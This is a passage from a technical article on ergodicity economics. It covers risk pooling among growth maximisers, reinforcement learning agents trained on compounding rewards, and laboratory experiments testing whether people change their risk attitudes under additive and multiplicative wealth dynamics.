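The sum of the random terms has variance N dt, so dividing it by N leaves a variance of dt/N. Sharing therefore keeps the drift at μ and lowers the volatility from σ to σ/√N. Subtracting half of the new variance gives a time-average growth rate of

μ − σ²/(2N).

The first partner helps most, because sharing with one other person halves the growth lost to volatility. For the asset with 6% drift and 20% volatility, growth is 4% a year alone, 5% in a pair and 5.5% in a group of four. Under additive dynamics, sharing would make each member's gains steadier but would not change their average.

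Peters says in *For to withhold is to perish* that economists undervalue cooperation because they judge it by expected wealth, which already grows as fast as the wealth of an infinitely large group that shares everything. That criticism is fair for anyone who maximises expected wealth, but economists have long recognised that pooling benefits people who dislike risk. Under Karl Borch's mutuality principle, for example, a group does best by pooling its members' separate risks so that each member's result depends only on the group's total.

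### Shared bad luck and unequal partners

As in evolution, sharing works less well if members tend to have bad luck at the same time. If any two members' random terms have correlation ρ, the growth rate in a very large group approaches

μ − ρσ²/2.

If the partners' returns have a correlation of 0.5, sharing with an unlimited number of partners raises growth only as much as sharing with a single independent partner would. With a correlation of 1, sharing doesn't raise growth at all, because the group behaves like one large player.

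Partners can differ in their prospects as well. Suppose that two people have drifts μ₁ and μ₂ and volatilities σ₁ and σ₂. If they share equally, both grow at

(μ₁ + μ₂)/2 − (σ₁² + σ₂²)/8.

The first person gains if this is more than μ₁ − σ₁²/2, their growth rate alone. When both volatilities are 20%, someone with a drift of 6% gains from any partner whose drift is above 4%. With a partner whose drift is 4.5%, both grow at 4.25% a year, compared with 4% and 2.5% alone. When the drifts are equal, the person with the steadier wealth gains only if their variance is more than a third of their partner's. An example in *Evolution of cooperation in networked heterogeneous fluctuating environments* (2019) has the same threshold.

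The formula ignores how much each partner brings. A person with $100,000 who starts sharing with someone who has $10,000 falls to $55,000 at once. If sharing then raises the richer partner's growth by one percentage point a year, that partner needs about 60 years to make up the difference.

### Leaving after a win

A similar problem arises after every round. When two coin players throw one head and one tail, the winner has 1.5 and the loser has 0.6, and sharing leaves each with 1.05. The winner gives up 30% of their money. Compared with playing alone for ever, continuing to share makes up for this after about seven rounds on average. For two holders of the 20% volatility asset, it would take about 17 years after a year in which one gains 26% and the other loses 14%. A winner who can leave for an equally rich new partner has no reason to share with the old one.

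Peters and Adamou avoid the problem by assuming that a mutation makes the members share, as when a common membrane joins cells. Yaari and Solomon argue that groups whose members all share will outgrow groups with defectors. This may limit defection in the population as a whole, but an individual can still gain by leaving at the right moment.

Fant, Mazzarisi and colleagues (2022), in *Stable cooperation emerges in stochastic multiplicative growth*, found a stronger reason to stay in a pool. In their model, two players continuously put part of their wealth into a common fund, at a rate each chooses, and divide the fund equally. If one player contributes at a fixed rate above zero, the other's wealth grows fastest in the long run if they contribute at a higher rate. Each therefore has a reason to contribute more than the other, and the rates keep rising. If one player contributes nothing, the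 other gets nothing in return and should not contribute either, so one of them has to contribute first.

The result depends heavily on the long run. As long as both players contribute, transfers keep their fortunes from drifting apart, so both fortunes eventually grow at the same rate. Contributing less than the other player makes someone richer but does not make their fortune grow faster in the long run. A player who contributes at twice the other's rate will typically have about half as much money for as long as the arrangement lasts. This gap matters to someone who wants to spend the money, but not to someone who cares only about the growth rate. When Fant and colleagues simulated the evolution of sharing, nearly everyone came to share almost everything with 2,000 rounds per generation, but sharing almost disappeared with 20.

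A laboratory experiment also gives little support to the idea that people cooperate to share risks. Cooperation usually declines as people repeat a game in which each can profit at the group's expense. Vesely and Wengström's *Increased cooperation in stochastic social dilemmas* found that adding risk prevented the decline. But correlated risks, which offer less to gain from sharing, prevented it just as effectively as independent risks.

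People can remove much of the temptation by signing a contract before anyone knows who has won. A court or a deposit then has to enforce the contract for only one round, after which everyone starts level and has a reason to sign again. Armstrong (2026), in *An ergodic theorem for multi-period mutual insurance*, proves that in a very large group, a series of short contracts like this can do as well as any long-term arrangement that gives no group of members in the same situation a reason to leave together. The theorem covers people with different preferences and prospects. Armstrong's mechanism generalises the tontine, in which those who die leave their savings to the survivors, by having people in the same situation insure each other for one period at a time.

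The condition rules out some kinds of sharing. Members of British pension schemes have a legal right to transfer their money elsewhere, and Armstrong concludes that this right is incompatible with schemes designed to spread market risk between generations. The theorem also assumes that members face no common risk they cannot insure against. It relies on expected utility or similar preferences and does not require anyone to maximise long-run growth.

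### Games between players who maximise growth

When people share, each person's result depends on what the others do. Game theorists analyse situations like this by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can raise their own expected utility by changing only their own strategy. *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* replaces utility with money and assumes that each player maximises time-average growth. Its main theorem is that the growth equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of an ordinary game in which each payoff is converted using the player's ergodicity transformation, such as the logarithm under multiplicative dynamics.

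Suppose that two firms with $100 each choose whether to fight for a market or yield. If both fight, each ends with $40. If both yield, each ends with $110. If only one fights, it ends with $150 and the other with $90. In one equilibrium, each firm fights with a probability p that makes the other indifferent between its two options. With additive dynamics, the condition is

40p + 150(1 − p) = 90p + 110(1 − p),

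so p is 44%. With multiplicative dynamics, the logarithms of the four amounts take their place, and p falls to 28%. The firms fight less often because a fall to $40 does more damage to growth than an equal gain in dollars can repair.

The game also has two equilibria without randomness, in which one firm fights and the other yields. These are the same under both dynamics. A second theorem shows that such equilibria never depend on the dynamics, because when every player's action is certain, every result is certain too, and anyone who prefers more money to less ranks the results in the same way. Compounding alone therefore does not make a winning coin player share. Once the coins have landed, keeping 1.5 is better than accepting 1.05 under any dynamics, unless the decision affects later rounds.

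### When expected value suits a group

Expected value is a good guide for a group that faces many independent risks and shares the results. A hundred coin players who share their gains and losses after every toss grow their wealth at 4.8% per round, close to the 4.9% at which expected wealth grows. They would do no better than a single player if they each kept their own winnings, or if they all depended on the same toss.

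A small stake can also make expected value a good guide, even for one person. If a contract's fee F and possible payout L are both small compared with the insurer's wealth W, the logarithm is almost a straight line over that range, and accepting the contract raises the insurer's growth by about

(F − pL)/W,

where p is the probability of a claim. This is just the expected profit as a share of wealth. The insurer with $1 million needs about $28 above the expected claim to cover the merchant's ship, but one with $100 million needs only 27 cents. The same applies to customers. Someone with $100,000 who has a 5% chance of breaking a $500 phone faces an expected loss of $25, and insuring the phone raises their growth only if it costs less than about $25.06.

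Many small contracts can add up to a large stake if the risks are not independent. Suppose the insurer with $1 million covers 100 merchants' ships at $1,800 each. Its expected profit is $10,000. If the ships sink independently, the result will usually be within about $74,000 of that, which the insurer can afford. If they all sail together and a single storm sinks all or none of them, the expected profit is the same, but the insurer has a 5% chance of owing $3.4 million, nearly three times what it has. Peters and Adamou point out that real insurers therefore set a limit on their chance of bankruptcy instead of simply maximising expected profit.

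## Reinforcement learning when rewards compound

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a number called a reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that links states to actions. The usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over an episode, which is one run of the task. Baumann, in *An ergodicity perspective on reinforcement learning*, traces this aim to the field's standard textbook, in which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto suggest that all goals amount to maximising such a sum. If each reward is proportional to what the agent already holds, this aim leads the agent to stake the same amounts as it would under linear utility.

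### Why the usual objective recommends staking everything

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, explain the problem with the 1.5/0.6 coin. The agent starts with 100 and stakes a share F of its wealth on each toss. The reward is the change in wealth. Over an episode these changes add up to final wealth minus starting wealth, so maximising the expected sum of rewards means maximising expected final wealth. After T tosses, this is

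100 × (1 + 0.05F)^T,

which is highest when F = 1. An agent that follows this advice loses about 5% per toss in the long run.

If the reward is instead the change in the logarithm of wealth, the rewards add up to the total change in log wealth. The expected value of that total is highest at the Kelly fraction, F = 0.25.

Some algorithms maximise the average reward per step over an endless run. This is not simply a time average, because they take the expected value of the rewards before averaging over time, so they would still stake everything on the coin.

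### What a standard algorithm learned

A real algorithm has to estimate expected values from a limited number of episodes, so it may not find the stake that the formula recommends. The 2026 paper therefore reports a test that Baumann, Noorani and colleagues ran in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023). They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that improves a policy in small steps, with its default settings. After 100,000 training episodes, they ran the policy 100 times for 1,000 tosses each. They repeated the test with two other rewards, the change in log wealth and the change in a transformation of wealth estimated from data.

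| Reward used in training | Median final wealth, from 100 | Mean final wealth | Growth per toss implied by the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 | −1.3% |
| Change in log wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 | 0.4% |
| Change in estimated transformation | 17,517 | 956,884 | 0.5% |
| No training, constant stake of 25% (calculated) | 50,000 | 25 million | 0.6% |

Baumann and colleagues do not report the stakes that PPO learned. A constant stake of about 69% would give the same median as the policy PPO learned with the ordinary reward. But a million runs at that stake would typically have a mean in the tens of billions, and when they ran the learned policy a million times, the mean was only about 48,000. PPO had probably learned to stake less when wealth was high.

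The policy also did poorly at maximising expected wealth. A constant stake of 25% has an expected final wealth of about 25 million, and the mean of a million runs would usually come fairly close to that. The ordinary objective favours large stakes, but it does not fully explain PPO's losses, because PPO did not come close to maximising it.

With the logarithmic reward, both the median and the mean match a constant stake of about 10%, well below the Kelly fraction. Baumann and colleagues say the figures vary between training runs, but the ordinary reward consistently did worse. In some runs with a transformed reward, the agent got stuck at a stake of zero.

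### Learning a transformation of rewards

The logarithm works for the coin because the designer knows how wealth changes. For tasks whose rules are unknown, Baumann and colleagues estimate an ergodicity transformation, h, from recorded rewards. For the coin, the method has four steps:

1. Play one episode with everything staked, and record the wealth before each toss and the reward after it.
2. Plot the logarithm of each squared reward against wealth and fit a smooth curve, which estimates the typical squared reward at each level of wealth.
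3. Make the slope of h at each level inversely proportional to the square root of that estimate, and add up the slopes to obtain h.
4. Train the agent on the changes in h instead of the changes in wealth.

At wealth x, the squared reward is either 0.25x² or 0.16x². Its square root is proportional to x, so the slope of h is proportional to 1/x and h is a logarithm. One recorded episode is enough because a different constant stake would multiply every reward at a given level of wealth by the same factor and would not change the form of h.

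The estimated transformation led to faster growth than the exact logarithm in the reported test. The results vary between training runs, so this does not show that estimating the transformation is better than knowing it.

Baumann and colleagues also tried an exponential transformation, which researchers often use to make agents more cautious. With the cautious setting, PPO always learned to stake nothing, which was still better than the policy it learned from the ordinary reward. With the opposite setting, which encourages risk, the numbers became too large for the computer to handle. Their analysis shows that the exponential is the right transformation when the sum of rewards grows with the logarithm of time. It does not suit the coin game, where wealth changes exponentially.

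They then tested their method on two standard control tasks using REINFORCE, which plays a whole episode before updating the policy. This let them estimate a new transformation from every episode. The baseline was REINFORCE with ordinary rewards, and they trained each version five times.

In the cart-pole task, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Training used 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, while the test episodes lasted 200 steps and used a pole twice as long. The transformed version came slightly closer than the baseline to the maximum score of 200. In the reacher task, the agent moves the tip of a robot arm to a target. After 500 training episodes, Baumann and colleagues made one section of the arm 50% longer. The transformed version still reached the target, while the baseline's score fell close to the minimum.

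These results concern how well a policy performs on a changed machine, and neither task has rewards that compound. The maximum cart-pole score corresponds to one point per step, whatever the score so far. The method should then produce a straight line for h, which would only rescale the rewards. The small improvement on cart-pole is therefore hard to explain by ergodicity. The improvement on the reacher task is larger, but five training runs on one modified arm do not establish why.

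### Adding growth to the objective

Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, keep the expected sum of rewards but add an estimate of the time-average growth rate, G. The agent maximises

(1 − λ) × expected sum of discounted rewards + λ × G,

where discounting gives later rewards less weight, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. At λ = 0, this is the ordinary objective. Sheng and Baumann prove that repeated updates of the estimated values converge if the growth rate is known exactly.

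In practice, the algorithm has to estimate growth from the rewards. It adds up the rewards from N consecutive steps, takes the Nth root of the total's absolute value and restores the total's sign. Sheng and Baumann call this a modified geometric mean. They combine it with multi-step Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action from several successive rewards.

For the coin, this estimate does not measure growth. Suppose an agent with 100 stakes everything and throws a head and then a tail. The rewards are 50 and −60, which total −10, so the estimate for N = 2 is −3.2. If the agent starts with 10,000, the same tosses give an estimate of −32, although wealth shrinks by 5% per toss in both cases. Taking a root reduces large totals by a greater proportion than small ones, which may discourage an agent from pursuing rare gains. In their 2026 paper, Baumann and colleagues report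 that the algorithm learned a winning policy for the coin at λ = 1.

Sheng and Baumann tested the algorithm on cart-pole and on Lunar Lander, in which the agent lands a simulated spacecraft. The baseline was the same algorithm with λ = 0.

| Task | Steps combined (N) | Result over 100 test episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 2 | Every tested value of λ above zero beat the baseline |
| Cart-pole | 5 | Most values of λ above zero beat the baseline |

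Both the median and the mean score improved. The mean would normally have fallen if the method had only traded expected reward for long-run growth, so the added term may instead have made learning easier, for example by reducing the influence of unusually large rewards. Sheng and Baumann describe the cart-pole rewards as relatively ergodic.

### Repeating the bet within an episode

A third approach keeps the same reward and objective but lengthens the training episodes. In Baumann's test of PPO on the coin, 10,000 episodes of 100 tosses produced a policy that lost money in nine out of ten trials. With 1,000 episodes of 10,000 tosses, the policy made money. Fewer, longer episodes make training less likely to include an extremely lucky history in which a large stake pays off.

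*Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts* (Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis, 2026) studied this approach with two kinds of neural network. In the first task, a safe action multiplies wealth by 1.2, while a risky one doubles or halves it. An agent that maximises expected wealth should switch to the safe action when the chance of halving exceeds 53%, and one that maximises growth should switch at 37%. Verbruggen and colleagues trained 40 agents for 10,000 episodes at each setting. With one decision per episode, the agents switched near 53%. When the episodes contained repeated decisions, the switching point moved towards 37%.

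In the second task, agents chose what share of their wealth to stake on a bet that either triples the stake or cuts it to a fifth. If both results are equally likely, an agent that maximises expected wealth should stake everything, while the Kelly fraction is 37.5%. Each agent trained for 100,000 episodes and staked the same share throughout an episode. Agents that played one round per episode learned stakes close to the all-or-nothing rule, while those that played up to 20 rounds came closer to the Kelly fraction.

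As in Samuelson's argument, staking everything still maximises expected wealth when the bet is repeated. The learned stakes fall because training includes too few of the episodes that contribute most of the expected wealth. When an agent stakes everything on the even-odds bet for 20 rounds, about 64% of its expected wealth comes from episodes with at least 19 wins. These occur about once in 50,000 episodes, so even an agent that always staked everything would see only about two of them in training.

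In long episodes, an agent mostly experiences typical outcomes, and Verbruggen and colleagues use this to teach it about growth. But their method works by preventing the algorithm from estimating its stated objective accurately. With enough additional episodes, an accurate algorithm should return to staking everything. Baumann points out that designers cannot easily tell in advance how many episodes to use or how long to make them.

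### Tasks without the problem

Many tasks have rewards that do not compound. The 2026 paper by Baumann and colleagues gives conditions under which the average reward over one long run eventually equals the expected reward per step. The environment must have a finite number of states and unchanging rules, and each reward must depend only on the current action and change of state. Under a fixed policy, the agent must settle into a single group of connected states without repeating a strict cycle. Keeping the water in a tank near a target level can meet these conditions. The coin example does not meet them, even if the agent can observe its wealth, because the distribution of wealth never settles.

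A task can break these conditions without making the usual objective wrong. Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that earns 90 points per trip on a direct route or 80 on a slower, safe one. On the direct route, the robot has a 1% chance per trip of being destroyed and earning nothing more. The direct route has the higher expected reward for a single trip, about 89 points. But its expected total can never exceed 8,910 points, however many trips the designer plans, and the safe route earns more than that after 112 deliveries. An agent that looks only one trip ahead will therefore mistakenly choose the direct route, while one that maximises the expected sum over a long enough period will choose the safe route.

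For the coin, the designer can solve the problem by using the change in log wealth as the reward. The algorithm still maximises an expected sum of rewards, but that sum now measures long-run growth. Verbruggen and colleagues acknowledge that logarithmic utility directly resolves the problem for investment portfolios.

The methods that estimate a transformation or a growth rate would be most useful when a designer does not know how rewards compound, but so far the compounding tasks in these papers are all simple bets whose best stake or action a designer can calculate by hand. The transformation depends only on accumulated reward, although the right one may also vary with the agent's state and actions. Sheng and Baumann's algorithm requires a limited set of actions, and designers have to tune both λ and N.

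## Experiments on whether people adjust to compounding

Peters and Adamou's theory predicts that people will take different risks when the dynamics of their wealth change, even if the amounts at stake in the next round stay the same. Two experiments in Copenhagen tested this by having the same people choose gambles under additive and multiplicative dynamics. Participants became more cautious when gains and losses compounded, by about as much as the theory predicts. This is strong evidence against the idea that people apply one fixed utility function to each gamble separately, but weaker evidence that they were maximising long-run growth, because limits on the payouts and simple habits could have led to many of the same choices.

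### Two predictions about one person

Researchers describe a person's attitude to risk by η, the parameter of isoelastic utility. Suppose they estimate η twice for the same person, once under each kind of dynamics. If people have fixed utility functions and judge each gamble on its own, the two estimates should be equal apart from noise, though η may differ between people. If people maximise time-average growth, everyone's η should be 0 under additive dynamics and 1 under multiplicative dynamics.

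An experiment with only one kind of dynamics cannot distinguish between the two predictions. In 2017 Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey published an experiment in which people repeatedly bet a share of their money on a biased coin. *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the mean stake was about 15%, fairly close to the 20% that gives the fastest growth, but that stakes varied widely. Someone with a fixed η of about 1.3 would also stake 15% on the 60/40 bet, where 20% also gives the fastest growth.

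### The first Copenhagen experiment

Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021) tested the same people under additive and multiplicative dynamics in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*. They analysed the choices of 18 people, who each spent two days in a brain scanner. On each day, a participant received 1,000 Danish kroner (about $155) and learned what nine abstract images did to this money. On the additive day, one image changed nothing and the others each added or subtracted a fixed amount of up to 428 kroner. On the multiplicative day, each image multiplied the participant's wealth by a factor between 0.447 and 2.239.

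After watching more than 300 images change their wealth, participants made 312 choices, each between two pairs of images. Each image in the chosen pair had a 50% chance of being the result. Participants did not see the results. At the end of the day, a computer picked ten of them at random and applied them to the participant's wealth. The instructions were identical on both days and did not mention that the dynamics differed.

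Suppose one pair multiplies wealth by 2.239 or 0.447, and the other by 1.496 or 0.818. The first pair has the higher expected factor, 1.34 compared with 1.16. But in the long run, the first leaves wealth almost unchanged, while the second increases it by about 11% per round. A person with η = 0 would choose the first pair, and a person with η = 1 would choose the second.

Meder and colleagues assumed that people choose the gamble with the higher expected utility more consistently when its advantage is larger, and estimated the η that best fitted each person's choices. The most likely values across the group were 0.15 on the additive day and 1.15 on the multiplicative day. On average, η was 1.001 higher on the multiplicative day, with a 95% interval from 0.83 to 1.17. Every participant's two estimates were closer to 0 on the additive day and 1 on the multiplicative day than to any pair of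 equal values.

The results were less clear on the 25 choices per day for which linear and logarithmic utility favour different gambles. On the multiplicative day, participants chose the gamble favoured by logarithmic utility 72% of the time. On the additive day, they chose it 49% of the time (interval 40% to 59%), although people with linear utility should usually have chosen the other gamble.

An η of 0.15 doesn't fit this even split well. For example, one additive gamble might gain 428 kroner or lose 321, while the other gains or loses 107. At a wealth of 1,000 kroner, anyone with η below about 0.85 should prefer the first gamble. On the remaining choices, linear and logarithmic utility favour the same gamble, so the estimate of η depends on how consistently people chose it and on the assumed link between consistency and the size of that gamble's advantage. The experiment therefore gives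 better evidence that people became more cautious under multiplicative dynamics than that they had linear utility under additive dynamics.

### Students under time pressure

In *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (2022), Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues replaced the images with numbers. They analysed online answers from 81 economics students in Brussels, who each made 40 choices under each kind of dynamics. Apart from a few test questions, the two bets in each choice had the same expected value, but one was riskier. Both bets gave the same long-run growth under additive dynamics, but the safer bet always gave faster growth under multiplicative dynamics because it was less volatile.

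About half of the students saw a clock counting up beside each question. The clock had no effect on their results, but students who saw it finished somewhat faster, in a median of 579 seconds compared with 694 for the others. The two groups chose the safer bet about equally often under additive dynamics, but the students with the clock chose it significantly more often under multiplicative dynamics. In *The Brussels experiment*, Vanhoyweghen concludes that people who act intuitively tend to optimise for the long run, while those with more time can be misled.

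Vanhoyweghen and colleagues compared the two groups of students within each kind of dynamics, because they thought risk was too hard to compare from one kind to the other. The experiment therefore did not measure how much a student's caution changed between them. The statistical test also appears to treat a student's answers as independent of one another, which would make the difference between the groups look more certain than it is.

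The prizes are another possible explanation. Only the six students with the highest final capital won anything, so a good but unexceptional result earned nothing. This rewarded risk-taking, especially under multiplicative dynamics, where a lucky run can lead to a huge total. Students who had longer to think may have noticed this. The students had also studied expected values, and Vanhoyweghen and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced their answers.

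### The 2026 experiment

Skjold and colleagues designed a larger version of the Copenhagen experiment to answer criticisms of the first. They registered their methods in advance, and in *Are risk preferences optimal?* (2023) they stated that stable risk preferences across the two conditions would disconfirm their main hypothesis. A pilot with 11 people had already supported that hypothesis.

The researchers planned to test between 50 and 150 people, stopping once the data reached a Bayes factor of 10. At that value, one hypothesis makes the observed data ten times as probable as the other does. They recruited 68 people without training in finance, mathematics or related subjects. Eight failed a test of whether they had learned the images and two did not meet the entry conditions, which left 58.

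Each participant completed an additive and a multiplicative session on the same day, in random order. Each session started with three rounds of learning, in which participants saw 45 images change their wealth and then answered 15 questions about which of two images was better. They then made 160 choices between pairs of images, with 2.2 seconds for each. A coin toss decided the result immediately, and the screen showed the participant's new wealth. Participants received a fixed fee of 500 kroner (about $75) plus a payment that depended on their final wealth in the game. This payment ranged from 0 to 5,000 kroner and averaged 500.

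The group's estimated η was 0.10 (95% interval −0.08 to 0.27) in the additive session and 1.06 (0.66 to 1.46) in the multiplicative session.

| Experiment | Participants | Choices per session | η, additive | η, multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meder and colleagues (2021) | 18 | 312 | 0.15 | 1.15 |
| Skjold and colleagues (2026) | 58 | 160 | 0.10 | 1.06 |
| Growth maximisation | – | – | 0 | 1 |

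All 58 participants had a higher estimate in the multiplicative session. Their estimates were also much closer to the growth prediction of 0 and 1 than to equal values. On a graph, the point for the group's two values is 0.12 from that prediction and 0.68 from the line where the values are equal.

People who were more cautious than others in one session also tended to be more cautious in the other (correlation 0.44). Pure growth maximisation does not predict this, because it gives everyone the same η. Skjold and colleagues conclude that a complete theory must account for both the dynamics and personal traits, although the dynamics mattered more in their experiment. Age, sex, income and answers to questionnaires about risk-taking were poor predictors of a person's η.

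Skjold and colleagues also found that other differences between the sessions, such as luck or the variability of wealth, did not explain the shift. The shift appeared in both halves of the choices, so it did not depend on participants still learning the images. The results suggest that people can change how they treat risk within minutes, which Skjold and colleagues see as challenging the view that evolution gave people fixed utility functions.

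### Criticisms that the new design answers

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, criticised an early version of the first experiment. Their main objection was that Meder and colleagues applied expected utility theory to each choice as if it were the only one and paid out immediately. Participants received only a final sum, which depended on ten choices together, so Meder and colleagues should have applied the theory to that sum.

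They also suggested that the greater caution could have come from an aversion to unknown probabilities, which many people dislike even more than known risks. Participants could not work out the probabilities of different final sums. Because repeated multiplication is harder to judge than repeated addition, this aversion could have had a larger effect on the multiplicative day.

Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, argue more generally that no theory of decisions under uncertainty can leave out psychology. Skjold and colleagues attribute three concerns about the first experiment to Doctor and colleagues and to Ford and Kay. The two days may have differed in how uncertain the outcomes seemed, how much wealth participants expected to have, and how limits on wealth affected them. The new design deals with some of these problems.

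| Concern about the first experiment | What changed in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Participants had to guess their current wealth | The screen showed it after every choice |
| Only ten choices counted | Every choice changed wealth in the game |
| Researchers rejected learning sequences that took wealth below 0 or above 5,000 kroner | The computer drew the images at random, without these limits |
| Multiplicative effects are harder to judge | Participants did equally well on both learning tests, but these tested only the order of the images |
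| The payout had upper and lower limits | It still had both |
| The analysis treated each choice separately | It still did |

Meder and colleagues discarded more sequences with large gains on the multiplicative day and more with large losses on the additive day, which could have biased the first experiment. The shift persisted after the removal of this difference and the display of current wealth, so neither can be its main cause.

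The multiplicative session may still have been harder than the additive one. An image that adds 210.5 points always has the same effect, while one that multiplies wealth by 1.446 adds 446 points to a wealth of 1,000 and 1,338 points to a wealth of 3,000. Participants could pass the learning test by knowing which images were better, without knowing how large their effects were. If they were less sure of the effects in the multiplicative session and disliked that uncertainty, they could have chosen more cautiously there.

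Doctor and colleagues also point out that people may not give a 50% chance a weight of exactly one half. Someone who gives the better result a weight below one half will look averse to risk even if their utility is linear. If the weights are the same in both sessions, they cannot easily explain why people became more cautious, but they still affect both estimates of η. This matters because the exact values of 0 and 1 are the most distinctive part of the growth prediction.

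In their *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”* (2023), Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and nine colleagues, including Peters, say that Ford and Kay misunderstood the theory. They take the critique to claim that growth maximisation works only where there is no measurable uncertainty, and therefore gives the same results as a form of expected utility theory. They answer that uncertainty is large where their model applies, and that laboratory experiments have distinguished between the two theories. In their *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics*, Ford and Kay say that the reply misreads their paper and leaves their criticism unanswered.

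The experiments distinguish growth maximisation from one particular model of expected utility. Skjold and colleagues say that their "EUT model" is a specific interpretation of expected utility theory, in which each person has a stable η. They apply it to wealth in the game after a single choice. Expected utility theory does not require people to ignore later rounds, and accounting for those rounds can change its predictions.

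### What expected utility predicts over many rounds

Adam Goldstein argued, in a critique that Meder and colleagues cite, that expected utility theory predicts the same shift when applied to many periods. In *Are economists getting choice theory all wrong because of ergodicity?* (2021), Akhil Rao likewise rejects Peters's claim that the theory does not predict that people pay attention to sequences of gambles.

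A person with logarithmic utility can seem less cautious when additive gambles repeat, even though their utility function stays the same. Suppose this person has $190 and can bet on a coin toss that adds $50 or subtracts $40. They refuse a single toss, because its expected utility is slightly lower than that of keeping the money. If they can choose to play a second toss after the first, they accept the first, because a win would give them $240, enough to make the second toss worth taking.

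The size of this effect depends on how much the person expects to gain later. For small gambles, someone who cares about final wealth dislikes risk in proportion to η divided by that final wealth. If a researcher assumes that the game ends after the current choice, the measured value is approximately

η × current wealth ÷ expected final wealth.

Under additive dynamics, a person with logarithmic utility who has 1,000 points now and expects to finish with 5,000 has a measured η of 0.2. Samuelson showed that later rounds do not change this person's best choice under multiplicative dynamics, so the measured η remains 1. A fixed utility function can therefore lead to lower estimates of η under additive dynamics.

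This simple account predicts the direction of the shift better than its size. In the 2026 additive session, a participant who always chose the higher expected gain would have gained a little under 30 points per round and finished with roughly 5,000 points. With logarithmic utility, their measured η would rise from about 0.2 at the start to nearly 1 at the end and average about 0.6, but the group's estimate was only 0.10. The account also predicts a smaller shift in the second half of the session, and Skjold and colleagues found a shift in both halves. But participants may have misjudged how many rounds were left or how much they would gain.

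In the first experiment, only ten choices counted, so participants could expect to gain much less. Someone who always chose the higher expected gain could expect to finish with about 1,500 kroner. By the same formula, someone with logarithmic utility would have a measured η of about 0.65 on the additive day, compared with the observed 0.15.

The payout limits suggest another explanation, in which people have linear utility in both sessions. Meder and colleagues paid at most 2,000 kroner per day. Suppose a participant starts with 1,000 kroner and faces the multiplicative choice described earlier, with the same pair applied ten times.

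| Pair applied ten times | Expected wealth without a limit | Expected payout with a limit of 2,000 kroner |
|---|---|---|
| 2.239 or 0.447 | 19,100 | 1,050 |
| 1.496 or 0.818 | 4,300 | 1,670 |

A person with linear utility would choose the first pair if there were no limit, but with the limit they would choose the second, as a growth maximiser would. Rare fortunes raise the first pair's expected value, and the limit caps them at 2,000 kroner. On the additive day, the possible gains and losses are more even, so the limit has much less effect. A person with linear utility who knew about the limit could therefore look almost risk-neutral on the additive day and cautious on the other.

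The instructions that Meder and colleagues quote do not mention the limit, so participants may not have taken it into account, though few people would expect a laboratory to pay them hundreds of thousands of kroner. The 2026 experiment also capped payouts at ten times the average, and the researchers intervened when wealth in the game became very high or very low. These interventions kept the choices informative for estimating η, but they also reduced the value of rare, very large gains. To rule out this explanation, researchers would need to let payouts rise much further with such gains, which would be expensive.

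Meder and colleagues respond to the multi-period argument by saying that participants could not have done the necessary calculations. In the first experiment, they would have had to consider every possible sequence of choices and results. Lawson (2022) adds in *Expected Growth Criterion* that participants did not know how many choices they would face, and that working backwards from every possible ending would be too much for most supercomputers.

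This objection is fair if the theory is meant to describe conscious calculation. But participants had 2.2 seconds per choice, so they probably did not calculate expected logarithms either. If they could come close to maximising growth by intuition, they might also have sensed roughly how later rounds and payout limits affected their chances.

### Choosing by rank

A much simpler habit could also have produced a shift. Meder and colleagues spaced the additive images evenly in kroner and the multiplicative images evenly in logarithms. Suppose a participant ranks the images from 1 (worst) to 9 (best) and always chooses the pair with the higher total. That pair has the higher expected gain under additive dynamics and the higher time-average growth rate under multiplicative dynamics, so the participant would seem to switch from an η of 0 to 1 without knowing anything about dynamics.

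The 25 most informative additive choices are evidence against this explanation. In each one, adding the ranks favours the same gamble as linear utility, but participants chose that gamble only about half of the time. They cannot all have consistently added the ranks, though some may have done so, or may have done so when they were unsure.

Skjold and colleagues spaced their images less evenly, which makes it easier to distinguish ranking from growth maximisation. A rough calculation from their amounts, at a wealth of 1,000 points, suggests that someone who added ranks would appear to have an η of about 0.5 in the additive session and 0.9 in the multiplicative session. The measured values, 0.10 and 1.06, are further apart, so ranking could explain part of the shift but not all of it.

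Their own checks covered other habits, such as choosing the same side of the screen again after a win. A direct test of whether people add ranks would space the additive images evenly in logarithms, relative to some starting wealth, and the multiplicative images evenly in their factors, so that people who added ranks would choose differently from people who maximised growth. Showing the actual numbers, as Vanhoyweghen and colleagues did, would also make ranking less tempting.

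### How strong the main result is

As preregistered, Skjold and colleagues based their main test on partially pooled estimates, which combine each person's choices with information about the whole group. If someone's own choices suggest an η of 0.6 in the additive session, pooling moves the estimate towards the group's value of 0.10. Pooling reduces the effect of noise, and it fitted the data far better than estimating each person separately or treating everyone as identical.

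But pooling makes participants look more alike, and the test then treated the 58 adjusted estimates as separate measurements, which exaggerates the strength of the evidence. The average shift was about six times the standard deviation of the individual shifts, and the Bayes factor was greater than 10⁴³. The finding that every participant shifted upwards is also weaker evidence than it seems, because pooling pulled all their estimates towards group values that were far apart.

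The group's shift does not depend on this problem. The unpooled estimates are also centred well away from equal values, and the group's intervals for the two sessions do not overlap. When Skjold and colleagues applied the same analysis to their pilot and to the data from the first experiment, it again strongly favoured growth maximisation over a fixed η. These comparisons show which of the two models fits better, but not whether either is correct.

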